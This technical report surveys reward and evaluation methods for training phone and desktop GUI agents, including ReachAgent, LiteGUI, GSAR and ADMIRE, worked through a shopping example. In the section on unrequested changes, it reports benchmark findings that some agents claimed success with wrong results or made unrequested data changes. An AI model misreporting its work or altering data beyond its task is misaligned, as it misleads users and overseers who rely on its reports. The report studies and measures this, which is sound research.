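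In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) use only the agent's own mistakes as rejected actions. At each recorded step, they sample four actions from the current agent, discard any that are equivalent to the recorded one, and use the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. If none remain, they skip the step, whereas ReachAgent would fill in a random action. A 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on retail customer-service tasks rose from 21.7% after SFT to 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. The method also keeps an SFT term in the loss and varies the format of the actions, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of rejected actions alone.

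This method would often do harm on the shop's home page. It has no graph, so it counts any action that differs from the record as wrong, including the agent's most probable alternative, the catalogue, which has probability 0.3. An agent's most probable alternatives are more likely to be correct than a random tap, so hard negatives need a check like ReachAgent's more than easy ones do.

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) builds hard negatives from a graph of page elements instead. These are actions that are easy to confuse with the correct one because of their position, timing or both. For example, tapping "OK" before choosing a colour would be a timing mistake. However, the pairs are used to train a judge of web actions, not the agent itself.

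A randomly drawn action can also be correct. In the coffee example, the user wants a large black tea latte with extra vanilla syrup. The recorded action is to scroll through the options, but the list also contains "large cup", which the order requires. If the draw picks "large cup" and no program checks it against the subtasks, the pair could teach the agent to avoid a useful tap.

### The gain from each stage

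*BacktrackAgent* reports a second set of scores for ReachAgent, slightly higher than the originals, alongside scores for other models. It follows ReachAgent's success rule, according to its appendix. In the table, path match is the share of tasks in which every action matched the recorded one, either in click position alone or in both position and text.

| Training | Success, original | Success, retested | Path match, position | Path match, both | Step accuracy, position |
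|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileVLM, SFT | 39.78% | 39.78% | 34.03% | 22.68% | 76.20% |
| Qwen2-VL, SFT | – | 44.81% | 34.88% | 27.48% | 81.87% |
| ReachAgent, stage one | 44.85% | 45.33% | 37.82% | 27.48% | 83.34% |
| ReachAgent, stage two | 46.37% | 46.52% | 38.75% | 29.79% | 83.32% |

Most of the improvement over MobileVLM, the group's earlier model, came before any preference training. In the original results, stage one added 5.07 points and stage two added 1.52, less than a quarter of the total. The subtasks may explain little of the stage-one gain, since Qwen2-VL, a newer general model, reached 44.81% with plain SFT, only half a point below ReachAgent after stage one.

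The stage-two gain is small enough that it could be partly luck. The test set has 2,689 tasks, so the 1.52-point gain is 41 tasks and the 1.19-point gain in the retest is 32. When the group retrained BacktrackAgent with different random seeds and resampled the test tasks, its lead over ReachAgent varied by up to about 1.2 points.

Step accuracy hardly changed in stage two, but path match rose, so the agent made about as many mismatches as before, concentrated in fewer tasks. Judged by both position and text, path match rose by 2.31 points, more than success did. A path that matches the record also succeeds, so the share of tasks the agent solved in some other way fell from 17.85% to 16.73%. Judged by position alone, that share barely changed, from 7.51% to 7.77%. Either way, stage two seems to have made the agent follow the recorded path more reliably, with little or no increase in its use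 of other routes. A procedure that always prefers a Golden action could well have this effect.

Wu and colleagues also tested ReachAgent on Auto-UI, a large set of recorded phone tasks, but with only first-stage training, so that result doesn't measure the effect of the ranking. Auto-UI has one path per task and no page graph, so a program can't look up where a different action would have led. *BacktrackAgent* later reported Auto-UI scores for both stages. ReachAgent matched the whole path on 24.89% of tasks after stage one and 25.28% after stage two, both slightly below MobileVLM's 25.53% with SFT alone.

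### Missing edges and merged pages

The ranking can include only routes in the graph, and the graph has large gaps. Xu and colleagues list 3.1 million recorded pages, of which 998,334 are distinct. If each recorded page resulted from one action, the exploration tried about three actions per distinct page, while an example page in *MobileVLM* offers 55 possible actions. Because the exploration was breadth-first, coverage is probably good near the home page and poor further out.

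If the graph has no edge from the catalogue to the phone, the procedure marks a correct path through the catalogue as Incomplete and treats it like a path that ends with an empty cart. If the missing edge is on the current page, the action may count as Invalid instead. *BacktrackAgent* marks any action outside the page's recorded list as Invalid.

Typing is probably the worst case, because the exploration program had ten keywords for each app, so the graph contains few of the searches a user might make. An agent that types "mi 14" might find the phone in the real app, but the graph is unlikely to have an edge for that search.

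Merging pages causes the opposite error, in which a wrong path gets credit. The product page with white selected may differ from the page with black selected only in a highlighted box and a photo. If the two are similar enough to count as duplicates, the merged page no longer shows which colour the agent chose. The program would then have to look for the tap on "white" in the path. But an agent that taps "white", then "black", then "OK" has made the required tap and still puts the wrong phone in the cart. A check has to consider the order of the actions to catch this.

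### The preference for the shortest path

One reason to prefer short paths is that every extra action takes time and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake, as Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Success and Failure*. Long successful paths also often contain repeated taps and aimless exploration, which a developer would not want to reinforce.

Their own method is gentler than ReachAgent's. It starts from a score *s̄* for each successful path, which measures how much training has already raised the probability of its actions. Paths with low scores get a larger push upwards. The method then adjusts the score for length:

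$$\tilde s(\tau) = \bar s(\tau) + \epsilon\,\big(|\tau| - \mu\big)$$

Here *μ* is a weighted average length of the successful paths for that task, and *ε* is a small constant. The size of the push is proportional to exp(−*s̃*/*λ*), where *λ* is another setting. Suppose two successful paths take 9 and 11 actions and start with equal scores, so *μ* = 10. With *ε*/*λ* = 0.1, the push on the shorter path is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as large as the push on the longer one, and both paths become more probable. In a ReachAgent pair, the longer path is rejected, so training lowers its probability relative to the shorter path's.

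On OSWorld, the full method beat GRPO by 2.8 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model. The method also treats failures differently from GRPO and uses a different loss, so the length preference accounts for at most part of that gain.

Preferring the shortest path can penalize useful checks. After tapping "OK", an agent might open the cart to make sure that the white phone is there. That makes the path Longer, so a preference pair could have "declare complete" as the chosen action and "open the cart" as the rejected one. The check would be unnecessary if the agent never made mistakes, but ReachAgent fails more than half its tasks.

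*BacktrackAgent* suggests that agents do better when they check the results of their actions. Its agent carries out an action, compares the pages before and after, and tries a different action if the result looks wrong. This raised success from 48.46% to 54.11%, a gain nearly four times that of ReachAgent's second stage. Most of the gain depended on seeing the page the action actually led to. Success was 49.16% when the agent saw only the old page with the intended action drawn on it. The checks roughly halved the agent's speed and caught only 44% of wrong actions. They also relied on being able to step back after an error, which is impossible once a purchase has gone through.

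The group's reasons for adding backtracking are also criticisms of its earlier design. The researchers write that preference training depends heavily on the quality and quantity of the sampled data and ignores what happens after an action. They also count ReachAgent among the agents that still struggle to detect errors and recover from them.

Demonstrations without errors don't teach this skill. In *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), ordinary SFT raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's step accuracy but made it slightly more likely to get stuck in a loop. Training data with 30% artificial failures raised its recovery score from 29.7% to 45.5%. ReachAgent's Longer level could have supplied such examples, since it includes paths in which the agent errs and then recovers, but the pairs use these paths only as behaviour to avoid. Gu and colleagues also count an error followed by a recovery as redundant,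 but their method still reinforces the path, just less strongly.

One possible fix is to count only actions that neither advance the task nor give the agent new information. The count would then include looking at blue before choosing white, but not opening the cart to check it. However, path length alone can't distinguish these two kinds of action, and an agent could learn to add pointless checks if they were never counted.

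The shortest path in the data also needs to be short in reality. Xu and colleagues warn that paths from random exploration may contain redundant actions, but people who checked their filtered paths found little redundancy. The paths averaged 5.62 actions on simple tasks and 8.21 on complex ones, compared with 5.57 and 8.07 for the checkers. ReachAgent's filtering may have worked equally well, but these figures are for a different selection of paths from the graph.

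### What the pairs leave out

Since the chosen action is always Golden, no pair compares Longer with Incomplete. On the home page, the agent can learn that search is better than both the catalogue and the cart, but not that the catalogue is better than the cart. That matters if search isn't working and the agent has to choose between the other two.

DPO won't fill this gap by itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the method does not directly raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the pairs. The catalogue is worse off, because it can appear in ReachAgent's pairs only as a rejected action, so DPO directly lowers its probability. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2026) has the same limitation, as it trains a web agent with a related preference method in which the recorded path is always preferred to paths sampled from the SFT model. ReachAgent could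 remove the problem with little extra work by adding pairs of Longer and Incomplete paths, since it has already ranked them.

A preference pair also doesn't record how much better one action is than the other. Choosing "white" over "blue" saves a tap, while choosing "white" over "black" puts the right phone in the cart, but training treats the two pairs the same way. How much each kind of comparison influences the model therefore depends partly on how often it appears in the data.

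*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows in a synthetic test that DPO can make the best response the least likely when the comparisons are unevenly distributed. Three responses had true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the middle response and the worst, DPO gave the best response a probability of 0.21, the middle one 0.47 and the worst 0.32. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO improved on the starting policy. ReachAgent includes a Golden action in every pair, so it should avoid this particular reversal. But 82% of its rejected actions are random, so the least informative comparisons get the most weight.

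The Incomplete level is also coarse. It covers both an agent that puts a black phone in the cart and one that never leaves the home page. Gu and colleagues distinguish such failures by how long the path matches a successful one, and they penalise late failures less. However, they compare each path with the shortest successful one. If that path uses search, an agent that reaches the right product page through the catalogue and then chooses black departs from it on the first tap, so this counts as an early failure.

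Counting completed subtasks would avoid that mistake by crediting the agent for reaching the right page, since it failed only the operation. ReachAgent has the information needed for this count but reduces it to a single level. Numerical rewards can preserve the information, as in live training that gives partial credit for each subtask.

### Training and testing with the same rule

ReachAgent's success metric uses the same subtask rule as its ranking but ignores length, so both Golden and Longer paths pass.

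This makes errors in the graph hard to detect. Suppose the edge from the catalogue to the phone is missing. Training teaches the agent to avoid the catalogue, and the test also fails any agent that uses it. If the agent switches to search, its score goes up, even though both routes work in the real app.

*BacktrackAgent*, which follows ReachAgent's scoring, gives two versions of the rule for a successful path. In its main text, a path succeeds if it contains the final page of the recorded path, while its appendix also requires the essential pages and operations. In one of its examples, the user asks for today's gold price and the agent searches for "gold price". The search text fails the step-level test because its F1 score is exactly 0.8 and the test requires a score above 0.8. The task still counts as a success because the agent reaches the final page.

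That verdict is sensible, but the same rule could pass real failures. If the graph merges the pages for the white and black phones, a path that buys the wrong colour may end on a page counted as correct. The rule also lets the agent carry on after completing the task, so it could put the white phone in the cart, remove it again and still pass.

Neither this rule nor path match checks whether the cart contains one white Xiaomi 14 when the agent stops, which is what the user cares about.

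## Accepting several correct actions: answer sets and final-state checks

If a program can read the shop app's data, it can check the cart directly. It doesn't need a list of routes, because every path that ends with one white Xiaomi 14 in the cart passes. Many builders have only recorded screens, or an app whose data they can't read, but they can still credit valid alternatives without ranking whole paths. The table lists the main options, what each requires, and the typical errors of each on the phone task.

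| What earns the reward | What the builder has to supply | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| An action close to the recorded one | Only the demonstration | Passes a search for "xiaomi 13" but fails the catalogue |
| Any action on a list for the current screen | People to check a list for each screen | Fails correct actions that are not on the list |
| Any path through certain required screens | A running app and notes on which screens matter | Fails a route that skips one of those screens |
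| Any path that ends in the right state | A running app and a check for each task | Misses changes outside the fields it checks |

### Wider matching tolerance

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a very loose matching rule in one stage of training. Two clicks match if they are within 5% of the screen's width and height of each other. Two typing actions match whatever the text. An action that matches the expert's next action earns 1, and any other earns 0.

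On a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, this allows 54 pixels sideways and 120 up or down. If "black" is 100 pixels below "white" in a list of colours, tapping either one earns the full reward. Tapping the catalogue icon on the far side of the home page still earns nothing.

The text rule can reinforce mistakes. Suppose five of eight samples at the search box type "xiaomi 14", two type "xiaomi 13" and one taps the cart. All seven typing actions earn a reward of 1 and get an advantage of +0.354, so training also makes the search for the wrong phone more likely.

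*MobileForge* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores actions more strictly, giving 0.2 for the right type of action and up to 0.8 for its details. If "xiaomi 13" earns nothing for its details, the correct searches get an advantage of +0.72, the wrong ones −1.05 and the cart tap −1.49.

Chai and colleagues also use their loose rule to choose which screens to train on. They sample *N* = 8 actions per screen and calculate how often two of them differ:

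$$\hat D = 1 - \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of samples that chose action *j*. They keep screens that score above 0.45, because the agent seems unsure on them. If four samples type "xiaomi 14" and four type "xiaomi 13", comparing the text would give 0.571. The loose rule gives 0, so this stage skips a screen where the agent types the wrong phone half the time.

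The 4-billion-parameter agent still improved during this stage, from completing 40.8% of unseen phone tasks to 48.8%. A later stage raised this to 50.2%. That stage mostly rewards the outcome of the task, so it can penalise a search for the wrong phone. The researchers did not try a stricter text rule, so it is unknown how much the loose one hurt performance.

### A list of accepted actions for each screen

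To build their benchmark, Im and colleagues started from recorded paths and had two large models propose other actions for each screen. Annotators removed the wrong proposals and added valid actions the models had missed, and a majority vote of three people decided each final list. This produced 12,339 accepted actions for 4,173 screens. Listing actions takes much less work than recording every valid path. For the AndroidWorld tasks, annotators had to visit 991 screens, compared with an estimated 6,533 to record all the paths.

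Because of this saving, the test doesn't check whether an agent that opens the catalogue could find the phone there. As in a test of step accuracy, the next screen always comes from the recorded path, so the agent gets credit for opening the catalogue but is then shown the search page.

Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement with human judges, but this figure seems to compare overall averages, not verdicts on individual tasks. Their test agent scored 33.97% on the benchmark and 32.27% when people judged its live runs, a relative difference of 5.3%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such a comparison. On tasks with the most crowded screens, the agent scored 47.91% on the benchmark and 17.36% with human judges. The researchers attribute this gap to the benchmark returning the agent to the recorded path, which is usually the shortest.

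### LiteGUI: rewarding the best match

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, use lists of accepted actions to train small desktop agents. The procedure has four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model carries out tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, and a program cuts the recorded paths into windows of up to three steps.
2. The same model proposes five actions for the last screen of a window, and annotators keep the correct ones.
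3. The agent being trained samples 16 outputs for that screen. A program compares each action with every accepted action and uses the best score as its reward.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the agent.

Annotators spent about 120 hours on lists for 11,000 screens, or around 40 seconds per screen. The program scores an action *a* against an accepted action *a\** as follows:

$$\phi(a,a^*) = \frac{10\,m_{\text{type}} + 5\,m_{\text{position}} + 4\,m_{\text{text}}}{\text{sum of the weights that apply}}, \qquad R(a) = \max_{a^* \in A^*} \phi(a,a^*)$$

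The type score is 1 if the two actions are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The position score is 1 near the centre of the button, falls to 0.5 at its edge, and is 0.5*e*<sup>−*d*/200</sup> at a distance *d* outside it. Text, which includes keyboard shortcuts, scores 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a partial one. If the accepted action has no position or no text, that term is left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

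In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a new folder in a file manager. The agent can right-click an empty area to open a menu, click the "…" icon in the toolbar, or press Ctrl+Shift+N. Suppose the recorded action was the shortcut and the agent's samples include two mistakes. One is a click that misses the toolbar icon by *d* = 200. The other is Ctrl+N, which opens a new window and, for this example, doesn't count as a partial match.

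| Sampled action | Correct? | Score against the shortcut only | Best score against the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press Ctrl+Shift+N | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right-click the empty area | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Click the "…" icon | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Click 200 away from the icon | no | 0 | 0.73 |
| Press Ctrl+N | no | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If the shortcut is the only accepted answer, the average of these five scores is 0.34, so GRPO would make the wrong shortcut more likely and two correct actions less likely. If the list is used instead, the average is 0.89, so all three correct actions get a positive advantage and both mistakes get a negative one.

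The mistakes still score over 0.7 because the action type has so much weight in the score. This does little harm when other samples are correct. But if every sample is wrong, the one most similar to an accepted action gets a positive advantage.

The full reward also includes a planning score. The agent writes a list of subtasks along with its action, and a separate model rates how well the list fits the task and the latest screens. The match has a weight of 60%, the planning score 30%, and the format and length of the output 10%.

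### What the ablation shows about answer sets

Before GRPO, the researchers use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. The agent writes an output for a recorded screen, and the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, gives its probabilities for each next token. The larger model also receives the accepted action closest to the one the agent proposed. An agent that tries the toolbar therefore gets guidance on using the toolbar rather than the shortcut.

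The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B, averaged over five runs. Lite-Bench is the researchers' own set of 160 desktop tasks.

| Training | OSWorld success | Lite-Bench success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.04% | 32.35% |
| SFT on single paths | 3.25% | 37.96% |
| SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 3.77% | 42.65% |
| Guided distillation | 11.56% | 55.88% |
| … then GRPO, one answer | 6.56% | 52.94% |
| … then GRPO, one answer and planning | 8.13% | 59.20% |
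| … then GRPO, answer lists | 11.84% | 60.58% |
| … then GRPO, answer lists and planning | 13.24% | 63.13% |

On OSWorld, the lists mainly prevented a drop in success. GRPO with one accepted answer cut the distilled agent's success rate by five points, while GRPO with lists raised it by 0.28 points, about one of the 361 tasks. Adding the planning score to the lists gained another 1.4 points.

The lists helped more on Lite-Bench, where success rose from 55.88% to 60.58%. However, Lite-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data, and some of its tasks differ from training tasks only in details such as the object named.

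The GRPO runs used no KL penalty. Yang and colleagues found that a small KL penalty improved results with an exact-match reward, so the one-answer run might have lost less with such a penalty.

Wu, Cai and colleagues also sampled eight actions on each of 50 screens to see whether the agent still used different routes. GRPO raised the share of accepted actions from 57% to 64%, while the average number of different accepted actions per screen stayed at 0.66. The researchers conclude that training preserved variety, but there was little of it. Given the final agent's two averages, it can have produced more than one accepted action on at most one of the 50 screens. It had one habitual action per screen, and because of the lists, training did not penalize that action when it differed from the recorded one.

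The lists are also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. Every alternative comes from five samples of one model, so a route that this model rarely takes is likely to be missing. A correct shortcut that is not on the list scores 0.71, the same as Ctrl+N. Training also never carries out the agent's actions, so an agent rewarded for opening the toolbar menu practices using the open menu only if some recorded path went through it.

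### Required screens

In a running app, a program can check where a path leads instead of comparing actions. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for phones. Annotators mark the elements that must appear on certain screens, and the benchmark checks that the agent's path contains them in order. To pass the task of emptying a Best Buy cart, the path must reach the cart page with the text "Your cart is empty".

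Some elements have to match exactly. For others, similar text is enough, so a search for "Excel" can replace one for "Microsoft Excel". The program can also treat two screens as the same page if the similarity of their contents is above a threshold (0.85 in the experiments).

In the phone task, the catalogue route would fail if an annotator marked the search results page as required. To write good requirements, annotators therefore need to know which parts of a demonstration are incidental.

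For 441 of the 496 tasks, annotators marked elements to check on only one screen, usually the last. The program's verdicts agreed with human judgments in nearly 80% of cases. That is far better than matching actions, but a training reward with the same accuracy would misjudge about one attempt in five.

### GSAR: comparing the last screen with a successful one

The most reliable way to check the final state is to write a program for each task, but this takes a lot of work. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, about 150 per task. An app update can also break these checks.

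*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) replaces the program with a marked screenshot of the completed task, called a goal-state anchor. GPT-4o explores phone apps, invents tasks and carries them out, while the system saves each task's starting state. A filter removes failed attempts, and the last screenshot of each successful attempt becomes the reference. A model then picks out the elements that show the result, which for the phone task might be the chosen colour and the number of items in the cart, and the system draws boxes around them.

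During RL, a judge model takes the agent's current screen, its earlier actions and the marked reference as input, and returns 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not. The researchers tested the judge on over 300 AndroidWorld attempts with known outcomes.

| What the judge sees besides the current screen | Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|
| Earlier actions only | 76.8% |
| Marked reference only | 86.4% |
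| Earlier actions and unmarked reference | 90.5% |
| Earlier actions and marked reference | 92.1% |

Across four judge models, the full method averaged 91.5% accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from having a reference at all, which adds 13.7 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. The boxes add 1.6 points, or about five attempts. They help a smaller 8-billion-parameter judge slightly more, raising its accuracy from 87.3% to 90.2%.

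GSAR's training results are less convincing than its accuracy as a judge. The researchers trained two open agents on half of a set of 86 tasks. UI-TARS improved by 23.2% on that half and by 8.1% on the full set. If these are percentage points, UI-TARS must have completed about three fewer tasks in the other half after training, because the gain on the training half alone would raise the overall figure by 11.6 points. By the same calculation, GUI-Owl's gains of 18.6% and 8.2% imply a loss of about one task in the other half.

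In a second experiment, the researchers trained UI-TARS on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the whole benchmark, including those 42. Success rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR as the reward and to 32.8% with AndroidWorld's own checking programs. These results differ by only three tasks, too few to establish how much the judge's errors reduced success. Training with GSAR was also about 15% faster per step, because the checking programs had to query the device after every action.

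Each task has one reference screen, which the researchers list as a limitation. If an agent buys the right phone and then opens the cart to check the purchase, it finishes on a different screen from the reference. The judge may still mark this as a success, but it has no matching reference screen.

A screen can also look right when the stored data is wrong. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that took plausible steps and declared success without checking that the app had saved or exported the file. Their work looked finished on screen but failed a check of the files.

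### Changes the user did not ask for

Suppose the agent puts a white Xiaomi 14 in the cart but also changes the delivery address. A check that covers only the phone gives this attempt the full reward, and GRPO then reinforces the address change along with the correct actions.

In *LegacyWorld*, Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave data in a bad state. They ran six commercial agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in medical and accounting software, and compared the relevant files and records before and after each run. The table shows results for four of the agents when they worked from instructions written by experts.

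| Agent | Correct result | Failed, data intact | Reported success, wrong result | Failed, data changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |

In one run, an agent added a dental patient and reported success with plausible details, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. The "wrong result" column includes errors like this, unrequested changes, and cases where the agent merely returned a wrong value. Each task was run only once and is worth 3.6 points, so small differences between agents mean little.

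Unrequested changes alone can be much rarer. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) counted them on tasks that only required finding information, where any change is unrequested. An agent using a command line made such a change on 9 of 465 tasks, and an agent using ready-made tools did so on 2 of 466. Neither agent used a graphical interface, where a misplaced click can change something by accident. The benchmark checks only for the requested result, so on tasks that do request a change, an agent that also creates a duplicate record still passes.

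A stricter reward also compares the data before and after the attempt:

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{goal reached in } s_T\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\Delta(s_0, s_T) \subseteq P\}$$

Here *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s<sub>T</sub>* are the app's data at the start and end, Δ is the set of changes between them, and *P* is the set of permitted changes. *MobileGym* (2026) introduced the phone simulator that Wang and colleagues used. The simulator makes this comparison practical because it stores the whole state of its apps as structured data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) scores 507 business tasks in a similar way. It allows any series of actions, compares the final database with a correct one, and rejects duplicates and changes to unrelated records.

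The choice of *P* affects which routes the reward accepts. The search route to the phone leaves "xiaomi 14" in the app's search history, while the catalogue route does not. If the builder saves all the data after a search and requires an identical result, the catalogue route fails because the history is empty, and the reward again accepts only the demonstrated route. Reintjes and colleagues avoid this by listing the permitted and forbidden changes for each task, which makes the check more work to build.

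The two factors also have to be combined in a single reward. GPT-5.4 left the data intact in all 28 tasks but completed only one. A separate reward for changing nothing would favour an agent that does nothing.

Comparing the start and end states still misses anything the agent does and then undoes, as well as effects outside the data the program monitors, such as a message that has already reached another person. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that builders often can't predict such side effects when they write the check. It proposes separately reviewing the whole path for actions such as putting unrequested items in a cart. An attempt with a side effect almost always fails on outcome, but it loses only part of its process score, depending on how serious the effect was.

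## Paying partial credit for subtasks during live training

A check of the final state accepts any route to the white phone, but it pays nothing until the task is finished. On long tasks, an agent fresh from SFT fails most of the time, and a group in which every rollout fails teaches GRPO nothing, since all its advantages are zero. If the agent completes a task with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* rollouts in a group fail is

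$$(1-p)^G$$

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with eight rollouts per group, 66% of groups are wasted because every rollout fails when the success rate *p* is 0.05, and 92% when it is 0.01. Its agents work in a command-line terminal, not a GUI, but the arithmetic is the same. Before training, its 27-billion-parameter model solved 3.2% of its training tasks.

A milestone reward pays partial credit for each subtask completed. Suppose the phone task has four subtasks, each counting for 0.25 of its progress: open the product page, tap "Add to cart", select white, and confirm with "OK". Hu, Pramanick and colleagues multiply a rollout's progress by 0.25 and add 1 if it succeeds. Suppose that in a group of eight, one rollout succeeds, three select white but never confirm, and four stop at the list of options. Their rewards are 1.25, 0.1875 and 0.125 respectively, which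 give advantages of +2.47, −0.26 and −0.42. Without partial credit, all seven failures would get an advantage of −0.354. If all eight fail, the milestone reward still ranks them by how far they got.

### Where ADMIRE's milestones come from

In February 2026, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, applied this idea to phone agents. Their method, ADMIRE, takes its milestones from the agent's own successes:

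1. The agent attempts each task eight times, with at most 20 actions per attempt, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.
2. The first time a task has a success, GPT-4o reads that rollout and writes a short, ordered list of the essential steps. It replaces details with placeholders, as in "enter NAME as the note's name".
3. A program compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list. A small language model turns both texts into vectors and measures their similarity. Above 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and the program moves on to the next one.
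4. When a later rollout succeeds, GPT-4o revises the list if the new rollout shows a shorter or more precise way. Otherwise it keeps the old list.

A task therefore has no milestones until the agent has completed it once. By the hundredth round of training, 83.8% of tasks had milestones, and 92.7% had them by the end. The remaining tasks are the ones on which every group fails. ADMIRE doesn't help with these, though it makes better use of failures on tasks the agent can occasionally complete. For the remaining tasks, a person would have to write the milestones or supply a demonstration.

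The matching was right on 81.3% of 500 hand-labelled pairs of milestones and actions and took 11 seconds. GPT-4o was right on 85.4% but took 780 seconds. The matching compares only text, not the resulting screen, so a tap that failed to register could still match. A milestone with a placeholder could also match the wrong action. For example, "select COLOUR" fits tapping "black" as well as tapping "white".

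### Crediting successes and failures differently

ADMIRE gives every step its own reward:

$$R(t) = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{mil}}(t)$$

The outcome term is 1 for every step of a successful rollout and 0 for every step of a failed one. The format term is −1 if a program cannot parse the action and 0 otherwise. The weight λ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per round. The milestone term depends on how the rollout ended:

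$$R_{\text{mil}}(t) = \begin{cases} s_t\,h_t & \text{if the rollout succeeded}\\[2pt] \dfrac{k}{K} + 0.5\,s_t\,h_t & \text{if it failed}\end{cases}$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the step reached a milestone and 0 otherwise, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the similarity score, *K* is the number of milestones, and *k* is the number reached so far.

Take a list of four milestones, a similarity of 0.9 for each match, and λ = 0.3. The steps then earn the following.

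| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches a milestone in a successful rollout | 1.27 |
| Any other step in a successful rollout | 1.00 |
| Reaches the second milestone in a failed rollout | 0.285 |
| Any later step before the third milestone in that rollout | 0.15 |
| Any step before the first milestone in a failed rollout | 0 |

GRPO then standardises these rewards over all steps of all eight rollouts. Zheng and colleagues give the extra credit in successful rollouts only to steps that reach milestones, because these rollouts often contain needless taps. In failed rollouts, they give it to every step after the first milestone, because these rollouts would otherwise contain very little signal.

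### What ADMIRE gained

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open general model, in AndroidWorld. They tested both models there and on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks in a simulated app. The table gives success rates.

| Reward used in RL | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
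| Final outcome only | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o scores every step | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 28.4% | 55.6% | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Zheng and colleagues report a gain of over 10 points on AndroidWorld relative to the untrained models, but the gain over an outcome-only reward is 4.3 points for both model sizes, or five of the 116 tasks.

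Milestones should help most on long tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. On AndroidWorld's hard tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% before RL (three of 21 tasks), 9.5% with the outcome reward (two) and 19.0% with ADMIRE (four). The outcome-only model's breakdown by difficulty also implies 42 completed tasks in total, while its overall score implies 46.

Revising the milestones during training seems to matter less than having them. ADMIRE beat the fixed, human-written lists by three AndroidWorld tasks at each model size but did worse than them on MobileMiniWob++ at 7 billion parameters. In one note-deletion task, as the agent's behavior changed, it came to reach mostly the first two fixed milestones but kept reaching all four revised ones.

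The ablations support treating successes and failures differently. Removing the *k*/*K* term from failed rollouts reduced performance the most, and adding it to successful ones also reduced performance. Shrinking λ over time did not help, as the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on MobileMiniWob++ (62.0%) without the shrinking. Each round of training took 13% longer with ADMIRE than with the outcome reward, and 133% longer when GPT-4o scored every step.

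### Judging actions in segments of varying length

Milestones give no individual credit to most of the actions between them, and an agent that takes another route may miss the milestones altogether. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, instead wait until the rollout ends and judge the path the agent took. A 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the instruction and the agent's written responses and divides the rollout into consecutive stretches, each with one apparent purpose. The paper calls these stretches "groups", but this report calls them "segments" to avoid confusion with GRPO's groups of rollouts.

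For each segment, the judge first writes down what the instruction requires at that point. It then gives every action two labels, one for whether it worked and one for whether it helped. A fixed table turns the labels into a score:

| Contribution | Action completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive for the subgoal | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
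| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge scores each segment with the same table, then revises the segment scores after seeing the whole rollout. An action's process reward is its own score multiplied by its segment's score.

Suppose the agent reaches the phone through the catalogue but puts a black one in the cart. The judge might call the route useful and efficient at both levels, so opening the catalogue earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tapping "black" works as an action but is harmful, so it earns 0. If the judge also labels the second segment harmful, the correct tap on "Add to cart" earns 0 as well. Multiplying the scores prevents the agent from earning credit for competent actions toward the wrong goal, but it sometimes withholds credit from good actions.

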